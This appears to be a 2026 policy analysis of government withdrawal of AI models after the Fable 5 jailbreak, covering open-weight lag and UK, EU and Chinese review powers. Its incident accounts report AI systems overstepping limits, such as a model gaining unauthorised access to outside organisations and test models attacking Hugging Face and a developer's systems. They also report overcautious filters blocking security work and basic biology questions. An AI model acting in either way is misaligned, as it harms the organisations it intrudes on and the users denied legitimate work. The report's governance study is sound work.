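The lag is shorter in overall ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it as the time since a public closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Fable 5 was the first public closed model to reach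 Ergo's score, so Amazon, whose warning helped bring about the shutdown, has now published a model of about the same general ability for anyone to download.

These estimates depend heavily on the choice of test. In *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, open models lagged by 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. For hacking, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. UK AISI cautioned that open-weight developers might take longer to match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's later estimate is at the long end of UK AISI's range, which might mean that those jumps are harder to copy, but the two groups used different tests.

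UK AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix their systems before attackers can download models with similar abilities. If a withdrawal also cuts off defenders, they lose some of that time.

### Copies that nobody can withdraw

Taking a model offline does not affect copies running elsewhere. Tom's Hardware reported that in April, outsiders used information from a data breach to reach the restricted Mythos model. Anthropic could still shut out such intruders because the model stayed on servers it controlled. If a thief copied the weights, taking the official version offline would prevent no harm and would only cut off legitimate users, including defenders.

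Taking a model offline only partly limits distillation, or copying a model through its answers. A shutdown stops a foreign laboratory from collecting more of the model's answers, but the laboratory keeps those it already has and can keep questioning other models. Katie Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that Chinese developers did this with GPT-5.5 and other models during the June shutdown. She gave no evidence of how much they collected.

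Z.ai published the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after Fable 5 went offline. It was much weaker than Mythos Preview, but nobody could withdraw it once the weights were public. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to build exploits in a set of ten practical tasks. Even the refusals offer little protection, because users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model they run privately.

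Downloadable models can already help attackers turn security fixes into attacks, which was the worry about Amazon's technique. In October, Epoch AI reported that one such model, GLM-5.3, had created working attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

Officials worried about an open-weight model therefore need to act before its developer publishes the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured that model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publication. Moonshot could do this only while it had the sole copy, whether or not anyone had asked it to. Skilled users may be able to train some of the ability back in, but that takes more work than downloading a model that already has it.

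For a hosted model, too, a request is more useful before release. It prevents harm from the first day, and no customer has yet built anything on the model. Defenders still lose the use of the model during the delay, but they can plan around a delayed release more easily than a sudden withdrawal. But officials know less at that stage. Amazon had not found its bypass before 9 June, so officials would have had little to base a request on.

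### What the shutdown cost

Customers got almost no warning. Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script on 12 June that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model replied just before 9.58 p.m. Eastern time, and about a minute later the script got an error message recommending Opus 4.8. People could switch to that weaker model, but software set up to call Fable 5 would have failed until someone changed it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries.

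The loss to defenders is harder to estimate. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed Stamos's letter by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). But they also wrote that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. These claims are in tension, because if other models were just as good, defenders could switch to them and lose little.

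The letter makes more sense if Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are considered separately. CyberScoop reported that Fable 5's safeguards blocked so much security work that specialists were joking about it on launch day, so many defenders probably lost little when it went offline. The Project Glasswing partners lost more, because they had been using Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards. Attackers could not get that version through a public account, so withdrawing it prevented much less harm, unless officials were right that someone linked to China had access. Partners who still had Mythos Preview could presumably go back to using it, since the order covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

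Foreign customers learned that Washington could cut them off without notice. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote in a research note, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, that "you can't rely on something that could be switched off." Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Axios that the risk gave open models "a big advantage" and that export controls encourage buyers to look for other suppliers. *Fable's Return and Fallout* similarly argues that governments now have more reason to build their own frontier models.

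Reid and Chorzempa predicted that customers would leave but did not count any who had, and Fable 5 came back within three weeks. If they are right, each shutdown will lose sales and could also make the next one less effective, because customers who move to open-weight models will be using products that officials cannot have withdrawn.

### Does a pause buy time for repairs?

Officials can reply that a withdrawal gives the developer time to repair the safeguards, and that the repaired safeguards keep preventing harm after the model returns. In the small-gap example, if the repair prevented $0.2 million of harm a day for the next 180 days, it would add $36 million in benefit and turn a net loss of $11 million into a gain of $25 million.

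A repair counts as a benefit of withdrawal only if the company would not have made it while the model was running. Anthropic might well have made it anyway, because it had already promised to keep improving its filters and had Amazon's report. Keeping the model offline during the repair prevents harm only if the unrepaired bypass is dangerous, which depends on its uplift, meaning how much it adds to what an attacker could already do.

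Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Anthropic's new filter blocks, and in Anthropic's own tests it could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. If those tests are right, the repair took almost no capability away from attackers. Tom's Hardware added that a filter tuned to one known technique does nothing against techniques nobody has found yet.

The filter's false alarms are also a continuing problem. Moussouris pointed out that most of the organisations they affect will never qualify to use Mythos 5 instead. Soon after Fable 5 returned, some users reported that it was blocking basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

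A pause would be much easier to justify if a universal jailbreak gave the public most of Mythos's abilities, particularly if the developer could fix it within days. Even then, officials would not need to shut out everyone. The Commerce Department exempted approved users of Mythos 5 on 26 June. If it had done so from the start, it would have kept the public model from attackers just as well, and the approved defenders would not have lost two weeks of work.

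## How do the UK, the EU and China review models, and who can order one withdrawn?

US officials had to adapt an export-control power to take Fable 5 offline. British officials have no specific power over model releases. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to require a withdrawal since August 2026 but is not known to have used it. In China, a company must pass a government filing procedure before it opens an AI service to the public, and regulators can shut down services that skipped it.

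### Britain: access by consent

UK AISI can't require a developer to show it a model. It tests models before and after release with developers' voluntary cooperation, and had tested more than 30 by October 2025, according to an answer from the minister Kanishka Narayan in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that the institute was getting early access to the main new models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). His list did not include Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

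In return, developers get UK AISI's help finding weaknesses in their safeguards before attackers do, and test results that outsiders trust. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. It published its findings six days later, and security experts cited them widely, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Anthropic had just made alarming claims about the model, so it had much to gain from an independent test that largely supported them.

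The only changes developers are known to have made after UK AISI's findings are repairs to safeguards, such as OpenAI's fixes during the 2025 testing of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. No developer is known to have cancelled or postponed a release because of the institute's results. Some may have done so quietly, and a repair before launch can remove the reason for a delay.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes the limits of this arrangement. The MPs wrote that UK AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about safety. Access had already failed once, with Mythos 5.1 in September. The committee counted ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of any power to restrict or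 halt a model's deployment and weak protection against irreversible releases.

In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research group, asked for a regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it found harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

Without such powers, ministers can only ask. In a public speech on 12 October, Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." He named no company or model, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), and set no test for adequate control. A developer could ignore the request by deciding that its control was adequate. Narayan also said the government would legislate wherever necessary, which is at most a weak threat.

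#### The cyber bill

The UK government has sought new powers through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. On 12 October the Cabinet Office said it would explore changes to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, and consider how to get AI incidents and near misses reported. Within days the government proposed a new clause.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models and penalise those that refuse. This is an opinion piece by a critic of the clause, and the Cabinet Office had described a narrower aim. On Smith's reading, the law could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. That would be an awkward basis for reviewing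 a model before release, when no energy company relies on it yet. It might suit a withdrawal better, because officials could then point to the services that depend on the model.

Ministers have been much less keen on a general AI law. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 December that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had rejected one because it could cut Britain off from the newest models. Britain has no frontier developer of its own, so a developer that disliked a British law could sell elsewhere first.

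Smith cited research on the size of this risk. The Centre for the Governance of AI found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no frontier AI law, so something else must explain its 7%. If the EU's rate would also have been 7% without its AI law, that law accounts for at most about four releases in every hundred. Other EU rules that Britain lacks could explain some of those four. But these figures count all releases equally, and Reynolds worries about losing the few most capable models.

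### The EU: a legal power called a request

The EU's AI Act lets developers release general-purpose models without prior approval, but it requires them to document and manage the risks. Models that pose "systemic risk", a legal category for the most capable ones, carry extra duties. Developers can show that they comply by signing and following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in 2025. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, their framework for managing severe risks. By the time they release a model, they normally also send a report on its risks, test results and safeguards. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* explains that a developer can decline to sign and show in another way that it meets the same duties.

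The AI Office therefore usually reads about a model around the time customers get it, in a document the developer wrote. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which several civil society groups objected to this reliance on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about, for example, computing power and test results.

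#### From documents to withdrawal

If the developer's documents are not enough, the European Commission can use three powers. Under *Article 91*, it can demand documents and information by a set date.

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, either to check compliance when the documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests, and can request access through the model's programming interface or by other means, including source code. The request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing, which is much more explanation than the US government gave Anthropic in June.

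Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In practice, such a request is a formal order, because Article 101 allows fines for failing to carry it out.

The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The clause on withdrawal has no such condition. Read literally, it would let the Commission have a model withdrawn without testing it first, as long as withdrawal was necessary and appropriate. A developer would surely challenge that in court, and the Commission would find it hard to show necessity without test results.

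Before using any of the three powers, the AI Office may try to persuade the developer through a formal "structured dialogue". If the developer of a systemic-risk model then offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The developer avoids a withdrawal, and the Commission can enforce the promise. Anthropic also made promises to the US government before the government lifted the June controls, but no comparable statute made them binding or specified when the government would be satisfied.

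The Commission's text of both articles, dated 27 July 2026, shows no amendments by the Digital Omnibus, the law that postponed the act's duties for high-risk AI systems.

#### How strong is the threat?

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), a German account of the Commission's powers. For a large developer, 3% of a year's turnover is about 11 days of sales. Suppose that a developer makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, all from one model. Withdrawing that model from the EU would then cost as much as the maximum fine after

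0.03 × 365 / 0.2 ≈ 55 days

A developer that thought only about money would pause a model for a few weeks to avoid the fine, but might pay the fine rather than withdraw the model indefinitely. Few companies would decide on that basis alone, since defying the Commission would also damage their standing with European customers and invite further action.

A withdrawal under the act would apply only in the EU. Someone in another country could still use the model to attack a European hospital, while the hospital's security staff would lose access to it. For hacking risks, the Commission therefore has more to gain from a binding commitment to repair the safeguards, because the developer would probably apply the repair for all its users.

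#### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal questions, under the heading "Simple request for information", Mätzler wrote. More than 30 developers received them. According to KIberblick, the questions went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the office.

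This changed after the Hugging Face attack and another incident that summer, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to get their house in order and said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". This was also informal persuasion, but Regnier could cite a power already in the statute.

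OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents. The office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a Euronews report of 14 October. According to Uuk, the Commission was asking for more information in November, including how many incidents had happened and what the companies had changed since. None of the answers is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the threat of fines produced better information than the companies had volunteered.

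Legal experts disagree about whether the act applies to these incidents. The models that attacked Hugging Face were in internal testing and not yet on the market, so it is not obvious how a power to take a model off the market could apply to them.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, but nothing indicates that the Commission had used Article 92 to obtain them. The open letter in November urged the Commission to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines, which suggests it had not yet taken any of these steps.

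### China: permission to open a service

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most chatbots. Before launching one, a company must complete a security assessment and file the service with its local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. A company that builds its product on a model that another company has already filed completes a simpler registration. By the end of February 2026, companies had completed filing for 796 services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. Four months later the total was 988, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from AppInChina, a company that helps foreign firms enter the Chinese market. The increase averages 48 services a month,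 far more than any Western institute has examined in depth.

According to Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the CAC can take down an unfiled service, and is more likely to do so if the service has many users or produces illegal content. App stores must also check that a service has complied before they list it. Chinese officials therefore rarely need to ask a company to withdraw an unfiled service.

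#### What the assessment tests

China's main published criteria for reviewing models are in a national standard that took effect in November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard lists 31 types of risk in what a model writes. Testers sample the model's answers before any filter has processed them, and at least 90% must contain none of these risks. The standard also bars companies from training models on any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".

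Much of this concerns politics. The standard's 2024 predecessor included guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history, as the translators noted in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). That version listed eight of its 31 risks as violations of "core socialist values". These included inciting people to overthrow the state and harming the country's image, but also promoting terrorism and obscenity, so fewer than eight were strictly political. The other 23 covered matters such as discrimination, business secrets, privacy and inaccurate answers. The count does not measure how strictly officials judge each type, and they may well worry more about a political error than a factual one.

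The standard requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal content, and to answer all others, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid every sensitive subject.

A 90% pass mark may be workable for offensive or inaccurate text, but it would be far too low for the dangers that worry American and British testers. If a model gave usable help with one in ten requests for a cyberattack, an attacker could get that help by asking repeatedly. The Chinese filing system is compulsory and comes before release, but it therefore offers little reassurance about hacking. CSET's translators also doubted how far officials could enforce the stricter parts of the standard while Chinese companies were competing fiercely and replacing their models quickly.

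#### Open weights and overseas users

The filing rules cover services offered to the Chinese public, but publishing a model's weights for anyone to download is not in itself such a service. In October 2026 officials proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, to close this gap. Days later, DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

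An account affiliated with state television said the proposed controls would apply when a company transfers the technology or installs it on servers abroad, but not when foreigners use a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface. The US Commerce Department did nearly the opposite in June by restricting foreigners' use of a model that never left Anthropic's control. The Chinese approach is easier to defend as a way of managing risk, because it targets the copies that a company can't recall.

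Months earlier, Chinese officials had held closed meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, partly because of concern about American models such as Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). No instruction to any company has become public. Nine days after the July report, President Xi Jinping called for both open source and "controllability" in a speech. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded that the government had not decided how to balance the two.

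Chinese companies have continued to release open models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, but have become more careful about what they publish. Ma (2026) reported in the state-run Global Times article *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that MiniMax had removed some abilities from the public version of its M4 model and would give them only to a few approved Chinese research institutions. In MiniMax's own tests, M4 had broken published encryption schemes and attacked the company's systems. DeepSeek also adopted stricter rules for releasing its most advanced models.

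The article presents these steps as the companies' own choice. That is plausible for MiniMax, whose own systems M4 had attacked, but it is equally plausible that officials asked, or that the companies remembered the July meetings and acted before being asked. A company that needs the regulator's approval for its next product has good reason to treat a suggestion as an instruction. Chinese companies also have little freedom to complain about officials in public, so the lack of reported refusals is very weak evidence that they always agree.

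### Access, legal power and speed

| | UK | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| When officials see a model | Before release, if the developer agrees | Usually documents at release; the model itself on demand | Before a service opens to the Chinese public |
| What they examine | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | Compliance and systemic risks | Mainly the content of answers, including political content |
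| Power to stop or withdraw | None specific to AI models | Restriction, withdrawal or recall within the EU | Takedown of unfiled services |
| Requests before orders | Requests only | Optional dialogue, which can end in binding commitments | Closed meetings, hard to tell from instructions |

The EU's legal power has not given it earlier access to models than the UK gets by asking. UK AISI had Mythos Preview in April and helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, while ENISA's testing of Mythos 5 became known three months after that model's release. The UK's close relationship with the United States and UK AISI's head start in recruiting experts probably helped, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of legal power. But a company that wants help with its safeguards will show a model to capable testers whether or not they can compel it to.

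Legal powers matter more once the two sides disagree. When the AI Office found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents inadequate, it could repeat its questions under threat of fines. British officials could only lobby privately and wait for the US government to change its position when UK AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1.

If Amazon had taken its Fable 5 jailbreak to the Commission in the autumn instead of to the White House in June, the AI Office could have opened a dialogue and demanded Anthropic's test results. It could also have tried the bypass itself and made the company's new filter a binding commitment. Anthropic and the Commerce Department reached a broadly similar result in June, but only after the model had gone offline. Under the European procedure, Fable 5 could in theory have stayed available throughout.

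The procedure's weakness is probably that it is slow. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and the Commission's formal request to the company became public 12 weeks later. The Commission's powers did not exist for the first 12 days, and it was talking to OpenAI informally in the meantime. Even so, 12 weeks is more than four times as long as Fable 5 spent offline. If a jailbreak were truly dangerous, the Commission would have to skip the optional dialogue and go straight to Article 93, with much less evidence than the full procedure is designed to collect.

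## What staff, money, access and independence does a reviewing body need?

A government can judge a suspected jailbreak quickly only if trained testers are available when the report comes in. The United States has few of them. Congress gave CAISI (CAISSI since the autumn) $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press put this at about one-eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, which implies a UK budget of roughly $80 million.

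### The American centre since April 2026

CAISI lost two directors in just over three months. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job, partly out of antipathy toward Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Burns may have stayed at CAISI in another role, since a correction to Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, withdrew an earlier statement that he would leave. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and gave no public reason (Collins 2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent leader on 8 November, and Raman also has to run the rest of NIST.

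On 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out President Trump's order of 2 June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who reviews models and how much the public sees. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials on 30 June to ask about the pause (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

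The centre has published some research since June, although the Associated Press wrote in November that it had stopped. NIST's list of publications for that period includes assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, the joint British and American test of a third, Kimi K3, and two sets of guidance. American models appear in these assessments only for comparison. The pause therefore seems to cover reviews of American models, which an outsider would need to judge a request like the one in June. The centre published few of these before the pause either. The last pre-release test of an American model on NIST's list dates from before June 2025, when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute.

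### What the money pays for

The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated the cost of two larger versions of the centre in May 2026. A "limited" CAISI, at $26 million a year, could run basic evaluations of new models for the main risks. An "equipped" one, at $84 million, could do all the tasks it has under the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, including setting standards and tracking foreign AI.

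IFP's assumptions also allow a rough estimate of staff numbers. It took a salary of $195,200, near the top of the ordinary federal scale, and estimated that each employee costs about $350,000 in all. It then added 10% for other overheads and, on top of that total, 10% for outside contracts and 8% for computing. Each employee therefore needs a budget of

$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $454,000

| | Annual budget | Staff it would pay for |
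|---|---|---|
| CAISI's 2026 appropriation | $10 million | 22 |
| The same with a federal technology loan | $15 million | 33 |
| House bill H.R. 9363 | $20 million | 44 |
| IFP's limited version | $26 million | 57 |
| IFP's equipped version | $84 million | 185 |

These figures estimate how many employees each budget could support. IFP warned that the flat salary it used is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, so the centre's funding has been back to $10 million since October unless someone has replaced the loan.

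UK AISI's budget is close to that of IFP's equipped version, but it has not done proportionally more reviews than CAISI. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025. UK AISI seems to have spent much of its extra money on more thorough testing. It built simulated company networks, had laboratory staff try out protocols that models had written, and developed an automated way to find jailbreaks. The EU's AI Office is harder to compare because it also regulates. It can appoint outside experts for a single evaluation, which lets it add testers without hiring them permanently.

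IFP also calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of total government spending that Britain devotes to its institute. That figure is a poor guide to what the centre needs, because the number of models to test does not depend on the size of the government, and the two institutes test many of the same models.

### How many reviews run at once

The number of releases is a better starting point. On average,

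reviews in progress = releases per week × weeks per review

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, counted four Google releases in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026. If each review took the full 30 days that the June order allows, Google alone would keep the reviewers busy with

4/7 × 30/7 ≈ 2.4 reviews at a time

Five companies have testing agreements with the centre: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI. The table assumes that every release needs a review and that each review occupies six testers full time. Six is a guess, and readers can scale the last column for a different number.

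| Pace of the other four companies | Releases per year, all five | Reviews in progress | Testers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of Google's | 59 | 4.9 | 29 |
| Half of Google's | 89 | 7.3 | 44 |
| The same as Google's | 149 | 12.2 | 73 |

Even the slowest of these cases would require more testers than the 22 people that $10 million pays for, and some of them would be managers or work on standards. H.R. 9363 would pay for 44 people, exactly enough for the middle case if they all did nothing but this testing. But CAISI already has other duties. For example, it has agreed to help the government's purchasing agency evaluate models, and it tests Chinese models outside the June framework.

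The actual workload could be much lower. Some of Google's four releases may have fallen below the secret threshold for covered models, and variants of one model can share much of their testing. A developer may also offer a week instead of 30 days, which would cut the number of reviews in progress at any one time by three-quarters. But a thorough review would still take the same amount of work, so testers would have to do less of it or more of them would have to work at once.

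A body staffed for the average workload would also be short of staff in busy weeks. If releases came at random, the number of reviews in progress would follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. With an average of 7.3 reviews in progress, a body with seven teams would be at least one team short about 45% of the time. To have a team free for an emergency at least 95% of the time, it would need about 13 teams, or 78 testers. In practice, companies tend to release models at around the same time, which makes the peaks higher. OpenAI and Anthropic released three between them on 22 September.

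Computing power costs less than people but is still a constraint. UK AISI's simulated network attack has a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, an attempt that reached the limit would cost $1,000, and ten would cost $10,000. IFP's 8% share for computing would give a $10 million centre about $680,000 a year, or $7,600 for each of the 89 reviews in the middle case, which is not enough for one set of ten attempts. The equipped version would have about $64,000 per review. Developers can help by giving testers free use of their models, as long as they do not also decide how much use is enough.

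IFP wrote its estimate before Trump signed the June order, so it did not budget for 30-day reviews. It set aside $13.7 million a year for monitoring AI and running evaluations. At $350,000 per person, that pays for 39 people, slightly fewer than the middle case requires. IFP also assumed that good tests can last for many years, so the engineers who build them could later move to other work. That looks optimistic for hacking tests, because models quickly went from failing all of UK AISI's expert-level exercises to solving most of them.

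### Hiring people who could earn more elsewhere

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told a House committee in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". FedScoop reported that he said the centre struggles to recruit because private companies pay far more for the same skills. He wanted to bring in talented people for "tours of duty". NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also invites outside experts to join as guest researchers or collaborate through non-profit groups. IFP said the centre could use NIST's existing special hiring powers to pay senior staff more than the usual federal maximum.

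Short tours at the centre would bring in people who know how the newest models work. But testers who expect to return to a developer have a reason not to offend it, and they would go back knowing something about its competitors. The centre would need rules on which companies' models a recruit may test, and a waiting period before the recruit joins a rival of any company whose model they tested. These rules would make the job less attractive, so the centre would probably have to pay more.

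Burns's removal made recruitment harder, and money cannot easily fix that. Few people outside the leading companies have built frontier models, so many of the best candidates will come from a company that some official dislikes. They now know they could leave a well-paid job for the reviewing body and lose the new job within a week.

### Access, clearances and secrets

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns the centre to lead unclassified evaluations. The June order's threshold is classified, though, so testers without a security clearance can measure a model's hacking ability but can't tell whether the result exceeds it. Some testers therefore need clearances and secure rooms, or the NSA has to repeat part of their work.

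Early access also has to reach the right agency. IFP noted that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the country's critical infrastructure, still lacked access to Mythos weeks after its release. CAISI had more success because developers trusted it enough to hand over models with their safeguards reduced. Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) describes CAISI's experts as a trusted resource for the leading companies. Developers give that trust voluntarily and could withdraw it after a single leak.

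A reviewing body holds secrets from several competitors, including unreleased models and detailed accounts of how to get past their safeguards, so a thief might get more from it than from any single company. It is safest for testers to work on the developer's own servers and keep as little as possible, but the developer can then watch what they try. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for studying sensitive data and models without handing over copies. Such software could help protect developers' secrets and keep the tests private. IFP's limited version would lack the staff to protect developers' intellectual property actively, which is a serious gap because the body would ask companies for their most valuable files.

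### Judging a jailbreak in an emergency

Officials had about a day between Amazon's warning about Fable 5 and the Commerce Department's order. In that time, a well-prepared body could have reproduced the bypass, tried the same request on other public models, and told the commerce secretary how much uplift the bypass gave. This work takes a few hours if staff already have accounts, test software and a contact at the company, and much longer if they have to arrange these first.

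Testers would also need a way to report their results. They could use the severity scale that Anthropic and its partners are drafting, but its first criterion in effect measures uplift, and NIST's guidance on evaluating uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is still a draft. A scale written by developers would be more convincing if government testers did the scoring and the two sides had agreed beforehand which score justifies a pause.

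The government's newest emergency guidance does not fill the gap. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends that developers and testers score the severity of incidents, rehearse their response, build a way to shut models down fast, and notify the government. It applies when an AI agent does something significant that nobody instructed it to do, which excludes jailbreaks, because a jailbroken model is following a user's instructions. The guidance also leaves the severity scores for future work.

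It does apply to the reviewers, who run the most capable agents with some of their safeguards off. In July, agents in one of UK AISI's exercises acted against real people and organisations. Among other precautions, the guidance advises limiting agents' network access to an approved list. A reviewing body therefore needs security engineers as well as testers, but IFP's estimates do not list the engineers separately.

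In May, more than 400 people from government, industry and universities attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the remaining work includes clarifying the responsibilities of developers, the businesses that deploy their models, and users. For jailbreaks, a one-page procedure could state whom to call, who tests the claim, how long they have, and who may ask for a pause before testing is finished.

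Keeping a team idle in case of emergencies is expensive. It would be cheaper to let an emergency interrupt a routine review, with an agreement that the delayed developer gets its lost days back or may release on schedule. Developers are more likely to accept this arrangement if emergencies are rare and the centre explains each one afterwards.

### How close should reviewers be to the White House?

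On 12 October The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed an official's explanation that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. In November the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, citing two former officials who said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

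The June dispute supports the case for moving CAISI closer to the president, since as far as is publicly known nobody consulted it before the order. Transformer argued that the American system for vetting models has little influence over outcomes, whereas UK AISI is its government's main office for overseeing frontier AI. Even independent testers achieve little if decision-makers do not consult them. Some people told the Associated Press that working near the president could also bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

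Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. The centre's remit adds to this worry because it includes both testing American companies' models and protecting those companies from burdensome foreign regulation. Officials could also face pressure to write a harsh report on a company the White House dislikes. Outsiders would struggle to notice either kind of interference while reviews of American models stay unpublished. The Associated Press contrasted this with car safety, where the federal regulator crash-tests cars and publishes the data. Publishing a summary of each review a fixed time after the model's release, with classified details removed, would make interference easier to detect.

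The centre's closeness to the White House already has a short record. A Commerce official told The Information that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around April. Since then the White House has removed one director, another has resigned, and officials have paused reports. The Associated Press still put the budget at $10 million in November. The administration has requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, but IFP noted that it prepared the request before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. So far the centre has gained attention from the White House but no visible money, although budgets change slowly and six months is a short time.

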